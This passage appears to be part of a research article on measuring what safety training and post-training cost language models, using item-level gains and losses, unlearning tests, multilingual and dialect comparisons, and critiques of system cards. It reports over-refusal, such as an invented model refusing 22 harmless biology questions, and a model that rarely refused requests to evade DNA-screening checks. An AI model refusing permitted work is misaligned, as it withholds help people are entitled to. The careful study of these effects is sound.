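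The first two drops are intended losses, and the others are collateral losses, meaning damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Virology is the worst case by far, with accuracy on ordinary exam questions falling to about the 25% that guessing would give. Some developers might accept this loss in order to remove knowledge about dangerous viruses, but a medical student would have lost a useful study aid.

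The overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points because the four listed subjects contain about 500 of the benchmark's 14,000 questions. The other 53 subjects fell by about one point on average. CUT was still much more precise than the other methods in the comparison. One of them, SSD, lowered the WMDP biology score by only 10.3 points and the overall MMLU score by 17.

Even the 0.7-point fall in college biology could hide larger losses. Of 144 questions, the model answered 94 correctly before and 93 after, so it could have started missing as many as 51 that it used to get right while gaining 50 others.

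Some later papers report less detail. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that suppresses knowledge while a model runs, without changing its weights. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. The small MMLU change can't rule out serious damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary computer security. MMLU has only 100 questions on that subject, so a fall from 63% to the guessing level of 25% would lower the overall score by less than 0.3 points. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes another removal method, also checks for unintended damage with a single score for all 57 MMLU subjects.

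The tests of hazardous knowledge include harmless questions too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports a manual check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which didn't test dangerous knowledge. A perfect removal method would leave those 20 alone. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) therefore estimates the lowest score that such a method should produce for Gemma 2 9B, which starts at 58%:

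$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A score of 25% would look better than 30% but would mean that the model had lost harmless knowledge too. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives about 28%, higher than the 24.9% it scored after CUT. CUT therefore probably removed some of the harmless cybersecurity knowledge covered by the target test, though a sample of 128 questions makes this estimate rough.

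### Uneven gains in safety

Changes in safety can be as uneven as changes in ability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, without safety training. The final model gave fewer harmful responses than the original on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe prompts in 44 categories, but more on a set of 500 prompts chosen for their clearly harmful intent. A developer who reported only one of these tests could truthfully call the model safer or less safe, depending on which test they chose.

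They also tested SafeLoRA, a method that limits weight changes that would weaken a model's safety. For each model and task, they compared the safest SafeLoRA version with the most accurate version trained without it. On mathematics, the SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful responses (2.5% compared with 6.9%) but was less accurate (49.7% compared with 68.5%). The SafeLoRA version of Qwen3 4B was both safer and more accurate (78.1% compared with 72.8%). For Qwen3 8B trained on science questions, the SafeLoRA version was less accurate and slightly less safe.

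Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found similar unevenness after training that did aim at safety. Some types of jailbreak remained much more effective than others, while the differences between harmful topics were smaller. The most effective types also varied from model to model, so a developer can't assume that two models share the same main weakness.

### Refused, badly formatted or wrong

A model can lose an item because it refuses, answers in a format the scoring software can't use, or answers incorrectly, and each cause needs a different remedy. Suppose the invented model described earlier, which lost 27 biology questions, refused 15 of them, gave the right answer in the wrong format on 4, and answered 8 incorrectly. Adding harmless biology examples to the training data might recover the 15, and clearer instructions or better scoring software might recover the 4. Only the 8 wrong answers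 could reflect forgotten facts, and some of those may be retest noise.

The causes also affect users differently. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident wrong answer about a drug dose may act on it. In an emergency, however, a refusal can be worse than a rough answer.

Format failures can also distort safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes replied to safety prompts with a single letter or word. The automated judge rated many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter contains no harmful information. Qwen3 4B's harmful response rate appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% after fine-tuning on a multiple-choice science test, and some of that increase may come from the judge's errors.

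A few papers do separate the causes. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) compares several ways of making models more resistant to attacks. It counts meaningless answers separately from refusals and doesn't rank a model's over-refusal if more than 5% of its answers are meaningless. This rule is sensible because fine-tuning can severely damage a model; one of the paper's Llama models lost 29 points on MMLU.

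Refusals can be hard to identify. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss a polite change of subject. Al Hasan and Biswas instead had two language models judge each response. The judges gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

Hardly any studies of safety training alone report how many items went from right to wrong. The experiments on refusal triggers, political persuasion and DPO report only overall rates. Those rates can be enough for over-refusal, because a model that refused almost nothing before training has few refusals that training could turn into answers. Overall rates are much less informative about knowledge. For example, the one-point fall in MMLU that Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B could reflect losses on anywhere from 1% to 30% of the questions.

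## Uneven losses across languages and groups of users

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet counted the test items that models got right before post-training but wrong afterward, across 101 languages, although they studied post-training as a whole and not safety training alone. They tested six families of open models on a benchmark of 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word form, such as "the points system acts as a guide" and "the points system act as a guide". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

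Losses outnumbered gains in every model family, from 1.4 losses per gain in Qwen 3.5 to 5.0 in Gemma 4, whose 31-billion-parameter model lost 14.5% of all items and gained 2.9%. Compressing a model produces roughly as many gains as losses, so an imbalance as large as Gemma 4's must reflect a real change in how the model scores sentences.

### More losses in languages with less text

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The top tier has seven languages, including English, Russian and Spanish. The bottom tier has 36, including Gothic, Abkhaz and Wolof. Gemma 4 31B lost 8.0% of its right answers in the top tier and 25.4% in the bottom one. The net change does not show this difference, because accuracy averaged over the languages in each tier fell by similar amounts, 7.1 points in the top tier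 and 7.5 in the bottom one.

Some of the extra losses in the bottom tier are probably lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. Before post-training, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% in that tier. If a model with that score kept all its knowledge but guessed again on everything else, about 23% of its right answers would become wrong. In the top tier, where it scored 99%, the figure would be under 1%. The actual share lost this way is presumably lower, because models repeat many of their guesses.

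Chen and Jumelet partly addressed this problem by measuring how strongly the base model preferred the right sentence. Their margin is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two sentences' probabilities, so a margin of 5 means that the right sentence was about 150 times as probable as the wrong one. The median margin was 5.0 for the items that Gemma 4 31B later lost and 8.0 for those it kept, so weak preferences were easier to reverse. But among items with the same margin and similar grammar, the odds of a loss were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top one, depending on the family.

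This is good but not conclusive evidence that losses in low-resource languages have causes beyond the model's weak initial knowledge. Even strong preferences are often wrong in these languages. On one in ten items in the bottom tier, Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentence (a margin of −5 or lower). A model that makes such errors has probably also strongly preferred some correct sentences by luck, and comparing items with equal margins wouldn't remove those cases.

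Losses were also larger on rare grammatical forms. Gemma 4 31B lost 37.4% of its correct answers on the dual, a form that some languages use for exactly two things, compared with 11.7% on the third person.

### The same fall from different heights

A fall of five points means more in a language where the model was barely better than chance. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the fall by the number of points that the base model had above 50%. With *a* as accuracy before and *b* as accuracy after,

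$$\text{normalized tax} = \frac{a-b}{a-0.5}$$

Here, a fall is measured as a share of the model's original points above chance. Marx and Cummings do much the same for students, but measure from zero. In English, Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.2% to 96.2%, losing 3.0 of its 49.2 points above chance and keeping 93.9% of them. In Hebrew, it fell from 92.2% to 84.3% and kept only 81.2% of its points above chance.

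The table shows the same model's results by tier. The normalized figures are averages over individual languages and exclude 12 bottom-tier languages whose accuracy started at or below 50%.

| Text on the web | Languages | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Normalized tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 7 | 98.60 | 95.15 | 3.45 | 7.1% |
| Second tier | 38 | 96.77 | 92.49 | 4.28 | 9.3% |
| Third tier | 20 | 86.60 | 81.20 | 5.40 | 16.1% |
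| Least | 36 | 66.72 | 61.70 | 5.02 | 20.6% |

The third tier lost the most points, but the bottom tier lost the most after normalization. The normalized ranking is uncertain because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. For example, a language that starts at 52% and falls by one point has a normalized tax of 50%. The 95% interval for the bottom tier's normalized tax, 12.8% to 28.1%, overlaps the third tier's interval but lies well above the top tier's figure of 7.1%.

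### Counting by item or by language

Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the same set of answers fell by 11.6 points when every item counts equally and by 9.5 points when every language counts equally. Counting by item gives Czech, with 4,256 sentence pairs, about 25 times the weight of Kazakh, with 173. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points in Czech and by 2.9 in Kazakh, so counting by item makes the overall loss look larger.

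Neither average represents the model's users. Latin, Ancient Greek, Sanskrit, Church Slavonic and Old Russian account for 20,067 of the pairs, about one in six, while Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, accounts for 21. Weighting each language by its number of speakers would be more relevant to users, but much of the result would then depend on those 21 pairs.

The study is also limited to whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects, a small part of grammar. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences but gave the post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat template, the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Some of the fall may come from this difference in format.

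A second test suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the test format. When Chen and Jumelet asked the models directly which of two sentences was correct, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.4% before post-training and 82.3% after, a fall of 2.1 points, compared with 9.5 when they used sentence probabilities. Gemma 3 27B improved slightly. This comparison probably favors the post-trained models, since base models have had little training in following instructions. But people use these models by asking questions, so they may notice much less damage than the sentence-probability test found.

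The normalized tax averaged 1.4% for TinyAya, a small multilingual model, and 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. Differences in post-training may well explain much of that range, but the developers haven't published their training methods.

### Speakers of different kinds of English

People who share a language can also fare differently. In an early study of this, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. Mistral 7B got about 8% right for each group before post-training. Two versions of supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

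| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Every group gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points in the models studied. Later preference training changed the scores much less.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole gap. A base model that can barely play the game will do badly for everyone, so no gap can appear. The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning favoured American English or taught the model to play and so exposed a weakness from pretraining.

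Ryan and colleagues also tested nine languages. On a reading comprehension test, scores improved in most languages and got significantly worse in none. On a test that required finding the answer in a passage, Bengali scores fell by 0.8% to 12.7% in all four finished chat models, even though two of the models improved in most languages. The training data is probably part of the reason. About 13% of the fine-tuning data for Tülu, one of the two models that improved, was in languages other than English, but only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr, whose data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages.

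### Changes in style, opinion and stereotyping

More recent before-and-after studies of user groups mostly measure something other than accuracy. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten series of open models through each stage of post-training. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies shifted towards the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.058 after DPO. For African American English, the score started at only 0.022 and fell to nearly zero.

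The model could still write in African American English. When Kou and colleagues asked it to, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate found in real text. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before DPO, they also found that DPO favoured replies matching a user's British or Australian spelling over replies matching African American English or Singlish in all ten series. Two models can therefore reply to everyone in the same standard English even though training has shifted them in different directions.

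*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports a related pattern in all five model families it compares. British text was harder to predict than American text, and the gap was larger after post-training. However, in preference-training experiments on Mistral and Llama 3, *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that most of Mistral's hidden associations between dialects and personal traits didn't change significantly, while Llama 3's were slightly easier to change.

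In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to share the opinions of particular groups of Americans. They divided survey respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, they used DPO to train a separate version of each of four models. After training, each version agreed with its group more often, but some groups gained more than others. Agreement with Democrats was already higher than with Republicans and rose more, which roughly doubled the gap. Agreement with women started lower than with men, but rose about three times as much and ended higher.

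Training for one group also slightly reduced agreement with others. On questions where groups disagreed, the original models chose a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO, the models chose the answer of the group they were trained for 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. The average of those last two figures is clearly higher than 29.1%, so reporting only the average would hide the small loss.

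In a study closer to safety fine-tuning, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce gender stereotyping in Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, then tested the models on nine attributes, including nationality, disability and physical appearance. Half of the test questions don't give enough information to identify the person being asked about, so the right answer is a neutral option such as "unknown". Across all questions, accuracy improved for most attributes. On the questions without enough information, however, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability.

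This shows that an overall improvement in fairness can hide losses, but it concerns what a model assumes about people, not how well it answers them. Other studies do compare the quality of answers, but only in finished models:

- Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. Every family did worse on the second version, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
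- Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing to vary how fluent the English was, producing 190,911 versions. Across 34 open models, the least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones.
- *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both.

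These gaps matter to the people affected, whatever their cause. Without a test of the earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether they come from pretraining, safety training or a stage in between. None of these studies reports how many right answers a group of users lost through safety training.

### Small groups

Splitting a benchmark into groups leaves fewer questions in each, which makes the estimates for each group less precise. The paired standard error for a net change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If a language has the same gain and loss shares as Gemma 4 31B overall, the 95% interval for its net change is about ±1.2 points with Old Russian's 4,615 pairs, ±11 with 50 pairs and ±17 with Bengali's 21. The model's Bengali score fell from 100% to 90.5%, a difference of two answers. Since the base model had answered all 21 questions correctly, any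 change in correctness had to be a loss.

Even a large dataset can give uncertain estimates for narrow groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines how often two medical prediction models disagree, in data from more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. The disagreement was statistically clear for patients with heart conditions. For a smaller group defined by both age and heart condition, the estimate was high but too uncertain to act on.

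Testing many groups creates false alarms. If training changed nothing in any of 101 languages, separate tests at the 5% threshold would still flag about five of them on average, and would flag at least one 99% of the time if the tests were independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0005 here. Holm's method, which Elle uses, is less strict but gives the same protection. It sorts the *p*-values, the probabilities of seeing differences at least that large by chance, from smallest to largest. With five groups, it compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, the first two pass and the third fails because 0.020 is above 0.05/3. Two groups therefore count as significant, compared with four without a correction.

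Paraschou and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.001 for their finding on physical appearance in each of the three models. The finding would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine attributes and two kinds of question, which would require a *p*-value below about 0.003 in each model.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Reports often single out the group with the largest measured loss. As with picking the worst of several tasks, this tends to select groups whose results were low partly by chance. Suppose training has the same effect on ten groups, each tested on 100 questions, and each group's result has a standard error of 4 points. The worst group will then appear to be about 6 points below the average, and the best and worst about 12 points apart.

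Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects all the common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

If the observed changes in the ten groups have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25. Sampling noise with a standard deviation of 4 points accounts for 16 of that, which leaves a true variance of about 9 and a true standard deviation of about 3 points. Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the data and so adds sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues correct for both sources of noise. On a real income dataset, differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected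 one.

### Choosing groups in advance and pooling estimates

Researchers who choose their groups after seeing the results can always find one that did badly. Medical researchers therefore name the groups before a trial begins. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) gives 10 to 30 as a typical number of groups for checking whether a treatment works consistently.

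Researchers should also choose their statistical test in advance. Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured British and Australian spelling in all ten model series, but they used a test they had chosen later. To their credit, they also report the analysis they had originally planned, which pointed in the same direction in nine series but gave a clear result in only two. The later test sensibly compares replies to the same request, but the evidence is weaker than the ten-out-of-ten result makes it look.

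Partial pooling does for small groups what hierarchical models do for single questions: it moves each estimate towards the average. In the simplest version,

$$\text{pooled estimate} = w \times \text{group's result} + (1-w) \times \text{overall average}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where τ is the true standard deviation between groups and *SE* is the group's standard error. Continuing the example, let τ be 3 points and let the average change be −5. A group of 100 questions with an observed change of −15 gets a weight of 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, and a pooled estimate of −8.6. A group of 2,000 questions with the same observed change has a standard error of only about 0.9, so its pooled estimate is −14.2.

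The method works well when groups are broadly similar. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method for groups defined by several features at once, such as race and age. This method shares information between groups that have a feature in common, and it was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for the smallest groups.

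But *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that too much pooling biases the estimates, while too little leaves them unstable. If safety training lowered scores by 15 points for speakers of one small language, the pooled estimate of −8.6 would understate their loss by almost half. Only testing more questions in that language could show which figure is closer to the truth.

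## What evaluation reports show and what they should add

Developers usually publish evaluation results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, dangers and safeguards. Recent cards mostly compare the new model with an earlier release. This comparison helps someone deciding whether to upgrade, but it can't isolate the effect of safety training because so much else changed between the two models.

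### New models and their predecessors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports the rate of safe responses in each category of harm, using difficult prompts that resemble real conversations, and gives 95% intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreaks. It also covers over-refusal separately from harm, by plotting how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessors on both.

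However, these are all rates for whole categories, so they don't show how many prompts the old model handled well but the new one doesn't.

An average over all users would also miss a deliberate difference in how the model treats them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A virologist whom OpenAI flags by mistake could lose answers that everyone else still gets, and only a separate over-refusal rate for flagged users would show how often the model wrongly refuses them. The card has a separate table for users under 18, but its six categories, such as gore and eating disorders, measure whether the model is cautious enough, not how often it refuses teenagers' harmless questions.

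Even a simple breakdown by category can be informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 compares GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers quickly, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before answering, with their GPT-5.1 counterparts. The table below gives the change in each safety score, in percentage points.

| Category of prompt | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +11.2 | +23.1 |
| Self-harm | +1.3 | +2.6 |
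| Extremism | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Sexual content | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Violence | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Personal data | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | −0.7 | +17.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | −2.2 | +3.5 |
| Illicit activity | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| Harassment | −6.6 | +11.0 |
| Hate | −9.5 | +9.9 |
| Mean of the 11 categories | −0.6 | +7.6 |

The Instant version's mean score hardly changed, but five categories improved and five got worse. The model became safer for people who talked to it about their mental health, but its score for hate fell by almost ten points.

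OpenAI's table gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of prompts, so readers can't tell which changes are noise. An extra column with either would let them check. If we treat each pair of scores as coming from separate samples, the drop in the hate score would be statistically significant with about 110 prompts or more, while the drop in the illicit activity score would need about 1,500.

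Anthropic's card for its latest models also uses an earlier model as a baseline. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which teams wrote research reports with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

OpenAI and Google also group their capability results by type of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has capability sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. These sections test for dangerous gains, so a higher score is a warning, and they would not show that a model had become worse at anatomy or Hebrew.

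Developers who release their models' weights make that kind of loss much easier to find, whatever their reports contain. Anyone can download the base version of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* under a permissive licence, which let Chen and Jumelet count the model's losses in 101 languages without Google's help. Outsiders still can't isolate the effects of safety training unless a developer also releases the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

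### One model under two names

Anthropic comes closer to a clean comparison because it sells the same model with two levels of protection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Any difference between the two beyond noise must come from the safeguards, but these operate while the model runs and are not safety fine-tuning.

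Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had safeguards that could switch a task to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. R&D World (2026) compiled the resulting scores from Anthropic's system card. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model uses a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. On OSWorld-Verified, another test of computer use, both scored 85.0.

The 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench is an average over tasks that switched models and tasks that didn't. Apart from noise, only the switched tasks can differ, so if *f* is the share of tasks that switched,

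$$\text{fall in score on switched tasks} = \frac{3.7}{f}$$

If the safeguards stepped in on 10% of the tasks, the score on those tasks fell by 37 points, but if they stepped in on 50%, it fell by only 7.4. Someone who does security work every day needs to know which happened and can't work it out from the two overall scores. They could if the switching rate were published next to each score.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened with 100% of prompts. A ProgramBench score listed for Fable 5 may therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

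Customers of Fable 5 get the switching along with the model, so 84.3 is the relevant score for them, while researchers studying what the weights can do need 88.0. A good report would give both scores and count how many tasks were solved by the main model, solved by the substitute, failed, or refused.

Reports also need to label results carefully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a correction two days after publication because figures in three sections were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. Such mistakes are normal in documents of this length, but outsiders who see only averages have little chance of catching them.

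### Scores that leave out refusals

Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the independent evaluator SecureBio tested several versions of the model, all from the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Others kept the model's refusal training but lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The rest had the full set of safeguards.

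SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports accuracy and refusals separately and excludes refused questions from its accuracy scores. On a difficult virology test, the first version without classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved a little on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge.

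Refusals changed much more than accuracy. On a test that asks for help evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA, the first version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore means little unless the report specifies which version and safeguards the evaluator tested.

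The model sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio warns that such help could still transfer to the dangerous case. An evaluator who recorded only "refused" or "complied" would misdescribe these responses.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but it can make comparisons misleading because each model is then scored on a different set of questions. This problem was probably small on the virology test, where the versions SecureBio tested all scored between about 59% and 62% regardless of their safeguards. It would be much larger in the invented 1,000-question example, as the biology results below show.

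### Advice on what to publish

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell and colleagues argued that average scores hide where a system fails. They asked researchers to break results down by features of the problems and to release the result for every test item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argued for item-level data again in 2026.

Other proposals would require less reporting. Zhuang and colleagues recommend giving the numbers of gains and losses, and Miller recommends a paired standard error. *Beyond the Mean* recommends reporting the churn rate, which is the sum of the share of items that reliably improved and the share that reliably deteriorated. Reporting churn is clearly better than reporting the average alone, but a churn rate of 20% could mean 20% gains and no losses, or the reverse. Reporting the two shares separately takes hardly any more space, so there seems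 to be little reason to combine them.

Independent evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, for transparent outside assessments. SecureBio's full technical report includes a review of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against this standard.

Developers seem more willing to report standard errors than to follow the rest of this advice. In a blog post about Claude Fable 5.1, the software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's scores on a test of scientific investigations, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap far too large to be chance. Opus 5's 29.0% is not clearly different from Fable 5's score. But standard errors don't show how many tasks that Fable 5 solved Fable 5.1 then failed.

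Item-level results would show which questions a model gained or lost after safety fine-tuning, but publishing them might also leak the test questions. If those questions end up in training data, later models can score well from memorized answers. The best solution is to publish each question's identification number, subject, and outcomes before and after fine-tuning, without its text. Anyone could then count the gains and losses and run McNemar's test.

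No one can check whether a particular loss matters, or whether the subject labels make sense, without reading the questions. Some questions probably have to stay private, such as those that test knowledge of weapons or come from users' conversations. An outside evaluator with its own private tests can partly fill this gap. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed the model's refusals before release. Outside testing only works when the developer grants access and acts on the findings.

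### A fuller report on the invented model

The model in the 1,000-question example gained 110 right answers and lost 90. As before, running the old checkpoint twice produces about 60 flips in each direction. To complete the report, assume also that 22 of the 27 biology losses are refusals (an earlier illustration used 15), that one is a format failure and that four are wrong answers. The main table would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

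| | Old model to new model | Old model run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | +2.0 points (−0.8 to +4.8) | 0 |
| Gain share | 11.0% (9.1 to 12.9) | 6.0% |
| Loss share | 9.0% (7.2 to 10.8) | 6.0% |
| Retention | 87.1% (84.7 to 89.6) | 91.4% |
| Worst subject: biology | −25.0 points (−37.3 to −12.7) | 0 |
| Biology losses by cause | 22 refused, 1 wrong format, 4 wrong | about 6 in total |

As the right-hand column shows, noise alone would account for about 60 of the 90 losses and 60 of the 110 gains. If we treat the two loss counts as independent, the 95% interval for the extra 30 losses is roughly 6 to 54.

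Readers will surely sometimes quote the 9% and ignore the retest figure beside it, as some developers will worry. Putting both figures in the same row makes that mistake harder to make, though it won't stop a journalist who wants an alarming number. Leaving out the losses altogether would mislead people more.

The subject table needs the same comparison. If the noise is spread evenly over the questions, each subject's share of the 60 retest losses is proportional to its number of questions. The intervals are wider than usual so that, with 95% confidence, all five contain their true values at once.

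| Subject | Retention | Losses after training | Losses when the old model runs twice | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.4% | 10 | 18 | +20.0 (+12.9 to +27.1) |
| Law | 92.1% | 15 | 15 | +2.0 (−4.1 to +8.1) |
| History | 92.0% | 12 | 12 | 0.0 (−6.3 to +6.3) |
| Medicine | 76.4% | 26 | 9 | −13.3 (−22.6 to −4.0) |
| Biology | 61.4% | 27 | 6 | −25.0 (−37.3 to −12.7) |

Law and history lost the same number of answers after training as the old model loses on a retest. Mathematics lost fewer, as we would expect if training made uncertain answers more reliable. Training did reduce performance in medicine and biology. Even if biology were twice as noisy as the other subjects, the probability of 27 or more losses by chance would be less than 1 in 7,000.

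Wider intervals are also the standard way to account for the few bad results that a long table of subjects will always contain by luck. They make real declines slightly harder to detect with five subjects, but much harder with the 57 subjects of MMLU. If 20% of answers flip, a subject with 100 questions would have to fall by about 15 points before the MMLU table flagged it. The developer can test fewer subjects, chosen in advance, or write more questions for the subjects that matter most. Neither option does much for people who rely on a subject that nobody thought to select.

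A plot makes the pattern easier to see. In this one, each block stands for about two questions:

```
                  right to wrong | wrong to right
Mathematics                █████ | ███████████████████████████████████
Law                     ████████ | ██████████
History                   ██████ | ██████
Medicine           █████████████ | ███
Biology           ██████████████ | █
```

A developer who asks each question many times can draw a better plot, like the one in *Beyond the Mean*. It has one dot per question, with the old model's success rate on the horizontal axis and the new model's on the vertical axis. Dots below the diagonal are questions on which the new model does worse.

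A plot of changes by starting success rate should be accompanied by one that compares the old model with itself. In the Llama comparison, the updated model did worse on 105 of the 187 questions with the highest starting success rates and better on none. Among the 454 with the lowest rates, it did better on 163 and worse on none. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even without an update, so these figures alone don't establish that the update helped with hard questions and hurt easy ones. The second plot would show how much of the pattern to discount.

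### What the refusals reveal

Of the 27 biology losses, 22 are refusals. The other five could be run-to-run variation, because the old model loses about six biology answers when it runs twice. The new model has become less willing to discuss biology, but there is no sign that it has forgotten any.

That conclusion may be wrong for some of the 22, because a model that refuses to answer may also have forgotten the answer. A developer can check by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, or by testing a version that doesn't refuse, as SecureBio did.

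Leaving out the refusals would be misleading here. The old model got 70 of the 100 biology questions right. If the new model refused only those 22, it answered 78 and got 45 right, or 57.7%. Comparing 70% with 57.7% would suggest that the model had lost a good deal of knowledge. But the old model had answered all 22 refused questions correctly, so it got only 48 of the other 78 right. The fair comparison is 48 with 45, a difference of three questions.

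Automated judges can make mistakes when deciding which losses are refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o sort prompts by whether the user's intent was harmless, ambiguous or harmful, and agreed with it on 78 of the 100 they checked by hand. Sorting responses is a different and perhaps easier task, but a judge with that error rate would misclassify about six of the 27 biology losses, which is more than the number that were actually wrong answers. A person can read all 27 answers in an hour or two. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models' refusal rates didn't correspond to their harmfulness rates, so a developer shouldn't substitute one for the other.

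The developer may reply that the training was meant to make the model refuse biology questions, and for some questions that reply is sufficient. If the model now refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, the report should count that as a success.

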